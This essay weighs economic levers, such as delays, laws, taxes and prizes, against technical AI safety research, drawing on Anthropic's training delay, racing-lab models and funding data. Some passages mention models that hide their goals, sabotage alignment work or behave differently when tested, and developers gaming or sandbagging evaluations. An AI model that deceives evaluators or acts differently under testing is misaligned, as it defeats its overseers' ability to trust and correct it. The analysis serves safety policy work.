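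Even so, four releases don't prove that Google is developing AI as fast as before. Several models can come from one large training run, and the release dates don't show how long Google tested each model. The comparison still helps in judging Anthropic, which faced much of the same public pressure in the same months. That shared pressure can't by itself explain why Anthropic announced a training delay while Google kept releasing models.

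#### Anthropic's delay

Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic probably did postpone something, because its October prospectus had already mentioned a delay. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date.

Anthropic finished three training runs within about four months, so a wait until January looks longer than its normal gap between runs. But all three could have used the same pretrained base, in which case their dates are little guide to how often Anthropic normally pretrains. Anthropic will also lose less than six full weeks, because it is continuing smaller-scale research. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei expects this research to recover some, but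 not most, of the lost time.

Financial self-interest could explain some of the delay, since better security keeps a model that cost Anthropic billions from being stolen. Improving alignment (making the model behave as intended) also has commercial benefits, but is harder to explain by self-interest alone.

Amodei's earlier statements are some evidence of conviction. He wrote in a June essay, before the public learned of that summer's break-ins, that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". But Anthropic had just filed confidentially for its share sale, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the listing. That explanation is weaker now that the company has sold its shares, though it may need investors again.

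January 2027 is a better test, because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if safety progress is too slow. Anthropic could publish its requirements now and name an outsider to confirm that it has met them. It would fail the test if it started on time without showing any results, while waiting longer as OpenAI and Google pulled ahead would be strong evidence of conviction.

Checking the 14-day wait requires different evidence, because Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security work once it has approved internal use. Evaluators would need a log of every job that ran on the new model, and enough access to judge which jobs were really safety work. Diario TI says Anthropic presents its voluntary measures as experiments, so it could end the wait without breaking a promise.

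### Early signs of failure

Leakage often starts with activity just outside a rule's scope. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that rules based on a model's features, such as the compute used to train it, may quickly go out of date because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute it uses while running. Early signs of leakage would include several training runs just below the legal limit, or a shift in spending from training models to running them. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, which closes this gap, but a developer could still move work to a partner or another country that the law doesn't reach.

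When a company relabels existing spending as safety spending, its safety budget grows but no capability project shrinks. An auditor can choose 20 people who moved to safety teams and compare their tasks before and after the move. If most of them do the same work under a new manager, the larger budget doesn't reflect more safety work.

Developers can also concentrate on whatever an indicator measures. *How to game the METR plot* explains how they could do this with METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete. The test set's public documentation describes its tasks, so a developer can buy or generate training data on the same subjects. A sign of this would be a score that rises from 50% to 80% on the published tasks but only to 55% on new tasks of similar difficulty. Under a speed limit, a developer would instead want low scores, and could avoid training on the measured subjects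 while improving elsewhere. Evaluators therefore need secret tasks and should change them often.

Companies usually weaken a promise on paper before they openly break it. They change "will" to "aims to", move a deadline, or add an exception that mentions competitors. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests judging companies partly by how often they revise their safety frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. The second measure is more useful, because the first would count the February rewrite in the company's favor.

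Competition can also make a company hide problems while its official commitments stay the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which concealed limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Complaints from engineers or a sudden drop in what a company tells regulators would be an early sign.

Lobbying can weaken a rule before it takes effect. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* described the AI industry's push to override state laws and its new political funds, though it expressed doubt that such money swings elections. A year later Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed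 or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Soon after the draft leaked, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the part on state rules, and in his November essay Amodei asked for a federal law that lets states go further.

A critic can track how a bill changes by comparing every later version with the first draft. Higher thresholds, later start dates, smaller penalties and new limits on state law are visible in the text, even when the meetings that produced them were private.

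## How much to rely on levers and how much on technical work

People usually choose between economic levers and technical safety work as part of a specific decision, such as what a legislator's next law should do, where a donor's next million dollars should go, or how an engineer should spend the next few years. Technical safety work is research and engineering that makes AI systems behave as intended or reveals when they don't. It can make economic levers more effective, and developers may use its results because of those levers.

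Part of the relationship is simple multiplication:

share of risk removed = share of the risk that comes from developers using a safeguard × share of their risk that it removes

Suppose a safeguard removes half of a developer's risk, and the developers that use it account for 20% of the total risk. It then removes 10% of the total (0.5 × 0.2). A law that raises the share of risk covered from 20% to 30% removes another 5 percentage points, while research that raises the safeguard's effectiveness from 50% to 60% removes only another 2. If the law and the research cost the same, the law is the better use of money.

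However, technical work reduces risk more than economic levers when a safeguard is weak but almost everyone uses it. Suppose it removes 10% of the risk from developers that use it, and they account for 90% of the total risk. Raising its effectiveness to 20% would cut total risk by another 9 percentage points, while getting the remaining developers to adopt it would cut 1 point.

### Why research may need levers

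Developers underfund safety research partly because rivals can use the results for free. Suppose a method for catching deceptive models costs $1 billion to develop and would save each of three developers $500 million in expected losses. Together they would save $1.5 billion, but none of them has a reason to pay for it alone. A grant of slightly more than $500 million would give one developer a reason to pay the rest, and the public would benefit too.

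Developers may also leave a known safeguard unused because it costs too much. In the early-release example, the developer knows how to do the $3 billion of testing but skips it, so a better test wouldn't help unless it was also much cheaper.

Some safeguards are cheap. Suppose that software for monitoring everything an AI agent does adds 5% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the software would have cost it about $120 million. By contrast, a six-week delay for more tests could cost up to $4 billion in sales. A developer might well pay for the monitoring without outside pressure. Technical work that replaces an expensive safeguard with a cheap one can therefore make a lever unnecessary.

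Levers can also give researchers more time. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Safety researchers usually can't get that extra year themselves, because other people decide how fast a company develops its models. But the year helps only if they learn something in it, so the case for delay depends on the quality of the technical work.

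### When better safety research speeds up the race

Better safety research may lead developers to move faster. In Gan's model, a lab delays another month only if doing so removes enough danger. When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains for another month to remove, but a head start over rivals is worth as much as before. The labs therefore put more of their compute into capability research.

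The table shows the probability of catastrophe in Gan's 75% scenario, with and without this response.

| Change in safety research | Labs keep their old research share | Labs race | Common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% more productive | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% more productive | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice as productive | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |
| Safety share of compute raised from 5% to 25% | about 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

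(Gan doesn't report the 46%. It comes from putting a 25% safety share into his formulas while keeping capability research at half of compute.)

When safety research becomes more productive, labs race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. For example, a 25% improvement in productivity would lower the risk by 12 percentage points if the labs kept their research share the same, but speeding up cancels 3 of those points.

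The labs still keep about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain, so the result doesn't show that technical work is futile. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the racing risk to 44%. A common rule that can delay the labs by at most 12 months brings the risk to 47% without any improvement in safety research. A common rule with no time limit reduces the risk far more than either, but it almost stops capability research.

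Several assumptions produce these figures:

- Labs choose how much compute to spend on capability research, but not how much to spend on safety. Customers' payments don't count in the model, so a lab free to choose would move all its customers' compute into safety.
- Labs know how productive safety research is and adjust to it exactly. A real developer might not notice an improvement. It might also overestimate one, and then it could speed up enough to lose the whole gain.
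- Half of safety learning needs no compute of its own, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. A fivefold increase in the share therefore makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast.
- The reward for a head start stays fixed at the value Gan chose to make the labs race at 50% in the first place.

The model also becomes unreliable when safety research is less productive than he assumes. At three-quarters of the assumed productivity, the labs put 95% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 89%. At half, he finds no stable outcome in which all three labs behave alike. The direction of the effect is believable, since people take more risks when they feel safer, but nobody should base a budget on the 26% to 34% figure.

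#### Doing the safety work early

A government that imposes a safety share also has to decide when the developer should do the safety work and what the developer should give up to do it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this for a single regulated lab in the same 75% scenario. If the lab always spends 14.8% of its compute on safety, the risk falls to 58%. If it spends 25.8% until capability is three-tenths of the way to the end point, and 5% after that, the risk falls to 52%. Both plans reduce service to customers by the same amount. Early work lowers the risk more because it protects every later stage.

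The extra compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from research delays better models but also gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's baseline, the compute should come from research whenever research uses more than 64% of the lab's total. Anthropic may be above that level. At least 73% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

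The answer also depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures. The lesson about starting early seems more dependable, although he tests it only for one lab with no rivals.

### Objections to relying on levers

No known test can rule out that a very capable model is hiding its goals, so a government that pays for proof of honesty will get certificates that don't prove it. This is a good objection to tax credits for certified models. It is weaker against prizes, because the state pays only if a method works, and it doesn't apply to a speed limit on AI development.

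If research can't bring the danger down to an acceptable level, a lever may be the only protection left, because somebody would have to stop the developers and better research methods can't do that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates that even if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a government that cared about everyone's welfare would develop it only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. The exact threshold depends on how the paper values future income and risk.

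Another difficulty with levers is that nobody can reliably price a kind of harm that has never happened. This is a serious problem for a charge that rises with estimated risk, but a much smaller one for a waiting period or a rule requiring particular tests. Technical work involves similar uncertainty. A donor who gives $100 million to research on deceptive models is betting on a probability that nobody has measured, and so is an engineer who turns down another career to do that research.

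Legislation may come too late. The forecasts Gan cites put the median length of the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists, at 9 to 18 months. If a bill takes two years to pass and another year to take effect, it could miss the whole period. Researchers can start at once, but so can lenders, large customers and anyone with money for a prize, because their levers don't need a new law. Governments can also move quickly in an emergency, as the United States did when it ordered COVID-19 vaccines within months. That is a reason to draft a bill now, even if Congress won't pass it this year.

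A lever can also slow the wrong company. If investors put pressure only on the developer that listens to them, a less careful rival may take the lead. A rule that applies to several developers solves this problem among them, but not for foreign rivals. Technical work has a milder form of this weakness. A leading developer that publishes a better way to control its models makes its rivals safer, but may also help them sell more and catch up.

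Customers already pay for reliable AI, so developers have a commercial reason to improve reliability. If the government subsidizes that work, a developer can save its own money and do no more than before. A funder should therefore look for safety work that developers wouldn't otherwise do, such as preventing rare failures that mostly harm people other than the developer and its customers.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

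A safety score that improves whenever a model becomes more capable is a poor guide for such a funder. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common such scores are. They calculated one capability score for each of 26 chatbots from its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They chose this score to capture as much of the difference between models as a single number can (about 71%). They checked how closely a ranking by capability matched a ranking by each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

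| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (80 conversation questions, graded by AI) and capability | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (people vote for the better of two answers) and capability | 62.1% |
| One capability test and another, on average | 67.5% |
| What Ren and colleagues count as low | below 40% |

Researchers have used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment. But MT-Bench scores correlate more strongly with general capability than capability tests typically correlate with each other. They also correlate with training compute (79.8%). A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher alignment score as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

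A safety improvement can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. If larger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, people are safer. But developers will build those models for commercial reasons, so a safety subsidy adds little. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test can be unrelated to both capability and any real danger. The models they tested date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed.

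An auditor deciding on a tax credit could use the same idea. Suppose a developer's safety score rises from 60 to 75, while other companies' equally capable models average 72. Probably only 3 of the 15 points come from the developer's safety work.

Even real safety research can make models more capable. A method that keeps an agent on task for longer makes it more obedient but also more useful, perhaps including for building the next model. Gan finds that when a regulator has to fix a lab's compute shares in advance, whether safety work advances capability matters more than how productive it is. Not knowing its productivity adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk if the work doesn't advance capability. If it does, the added risk can reach 5.9 points in his baseline, because the regulator doesn't realize that faster progress will make up for some of the compute safety work takes, and so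 sets the safety share too low. If the lab has rivals, the capability gains would also bring dangerous models sooner.

### Safety research by AI systems

AI systems may soon make safety research much cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from a fellowship program run by Anthropic, describes AI agents assigned to correct faults in other models. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety scores at once. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards).

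The best methods greatly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The models kept most of their general capability, and their scores improved without requiring any gain in it, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of a smarter model.

In the same study, 28 experienced researchers also developed methods for the tests, and their methods did worse than the agents'. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who had at most eight hours and produced one-shot methods. More surprisingly, giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

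Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. The failures most likely to cause a catastrophe may be harder to recognize and measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. It argues that the plan could fail even if the AI neither sabotages the work nor reports that it can't find a solution, because some of the research involves vague questions with no clear way to check the answers. People and AI systems could then miss the same errors, and the developer would release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

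This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it is consistent with the success on measurable failures. If AI agents can fix most failures that have a good test, levers are less necessary for those failures, because the fixes become cheap enough for developers to adopt voluntarily. People who can judge whether the research is right would then be scarce. Extra funding can't produce them quickly, so a slower pace would help more. False confidence would also weaken some levers, since a charge or premium based on the developer's own risk estimate would be too low.

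### How much to spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much would be worth spending to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American government agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of the country's income per head. He counts only people alive today. His basic formula is

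s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk.
- η (eta) is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. As a cautious guess, he uses 0.01.
- δ (delta) is the chance of extinction, which he puts at 1%.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of average consumption, about 180 ($10 million ÷ $56,000).

Multiplying these gives 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of income.

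Jones then builds a fuller model in which the effect of spending depends on how much people have already spent. He assumes that the danger comes after ten years and that no amount of money can remove more than half of it. He also assumes that spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of income every year for ten years. This is much larger than the earlier figure, mainly because η comes out at 0.275 instead of 0.01.

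He also works out when it would be better to spend nothing, which is roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ (xi) is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's income would remove (0.5), T is the number of years (10), and W is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of income (0.6). The product is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the spending were five times less effective.

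Jones runs the model 10 million times with different inputs to allow for uncertainty. The best budget averages 8.1% of income. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The figure for the value of life has a fairly solid basis, but the figure for the effectiveness of spending is a guess. Nobody has evidence that spending a year's national income would remove half of the removable risk, and the recommended spending can change from a sixth of the economy to nothing depending on how effective it is assumed to be. A donor could reasonably conclude that it is worth paying a lot to find out whether safety research works before anyone spends hundreds of billions on it.

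His estimate also doesn't favour research over levers. He compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of their national income to fight a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Most of that cost came from reduced economic activity rather than research. By the same measure, a delay to AI that costs the economy 1% of its income also counts as spending.

Growiec and Prettner find that even with a risk of around 1%, society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate it. But they assume that the payment removes the danger completely, so the figure measures how bad the danger is, not how much to spend on research. They call current underinvestment "colossal" and cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The gap between that estimate and the 10% figure means little, because one is a share of publications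 and the other is a share of consumption.

### What donors give now

Donors' budgets are better evidence. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main charitable funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, rely partly on guesses, and include policy and training work as well as technical research. They exclude developers' own spending.

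| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten others | about $97 million | about $400 million |

One percent of American national income is about $290 billion, more than 150 times what these donors expect to give. Even if developers spent ten times as much as the donors, the combined total would be only about 0.07% of national income. The donors' spending is also small compared with developers' overall spending on AI. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, the donors' $1.85 billion would have lasted less than six weeks.

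Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs (the main kind of AI chip) and spend the revenue on safety research. A 10% tax on compute could raise up to $7 billion a year from Anthropic alone, nearly four times what all the listed donors expect to give. Spending the revenue this way might do more for safety than making compute more expensive, which can either raise or lower risk.

#### Money or people?

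It isn't clear that safety researchers could use that much money well. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $352 million to technical safety, security and training new people in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In September it began inviting founders to start new safety organizations, the largest of which could receive $200 million or more. Since it has to ask people to start organizations, it probably has more money than good places to send it.

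Smaller projects, by contrast, often go unfunded. Manifund reports that one $1 million grant round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but only 33 received money, at an average of about $30,000. A fund for research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems willing to accept correction) supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Some of the rejected ideas were surely bad, but reviewers in the $1 million round liked far more projects than they could pay for.

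Small, unproven projects therefore seem to be short of money, while large donors can't find enough experienced people to run big projects. If a safety researcher costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and support, the $1.85 billion would pay for about 6,000 researchers for a year, but the whole field may have only a few thousand people. Another billion would mostly raise salaries unless some of it paid for training newcomers or for automated research.

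### When to favour each

The best use of the next dollar or law depends on four conditions that people can partly check.

| Condition | Favours levers | Favours technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | Long enough to pass and enforce a law, or the lever doesn't need one | Too short for a law, with no bill ready |
| What holds research back | Money for known methods, or time to think | Ideas that available researchers could start testing now |
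| Number of rivals | Several, close together | One with a comfortable lead, or a few that already cooperate |
| Enforceability | Inspectors can count what the rule limits | Developers could break the rule without anyone noticing |

More time can help both levers and technical work. If dangerous systems are five years away, a legislature has time to pass a law and basic research has time to produce results. If they are one year away, a donor should favour technical work that developers can use in their next model, and levers that need only a signature, such as a contract condition. Even then, an organizer with good connections in Congress might do more by getting a bill ready than by funding another research team.

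A shortage of ideas is sometimes a reason for more technical work and sometimes a reason to slow down. A grant helps directly if untested ideas lack funding, but if researchers mainly need time to think, doubling their budget won't double their progress, and a delay may be worth more. In Gan's single-lab model, when nine-tenths of safety learning needs no compute of its own, slowing capability research is a cheaper way to reduce risk than taking more compute from customers.

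More rivals usually strengthen the case for a common rule, because each developer has more to lose by waiting alone and is less likely to adopt an expensive safeguard voluntarily. More rivals also make the rule harder to negotiate and enforce. If one developer is well ahead, persuading it to adopt a better safety method could address most of the danger, and technical researchers inside that company would have unusual influence.

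Some rules are easier to enforce than others. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, so they could help an agency check compliance with a limit on training. A rule that developers devote a minimum share of their resources to safety research is harder to check, because they can relabel other work as safety research. Until inspectors can catch this, legislatures should be wary of relying on such a rule, and donors could fund technical work on inspection methods. Better ways to verify how developers use their chips, or to detect a model that behaves differently during tests, would make several levers more useful.
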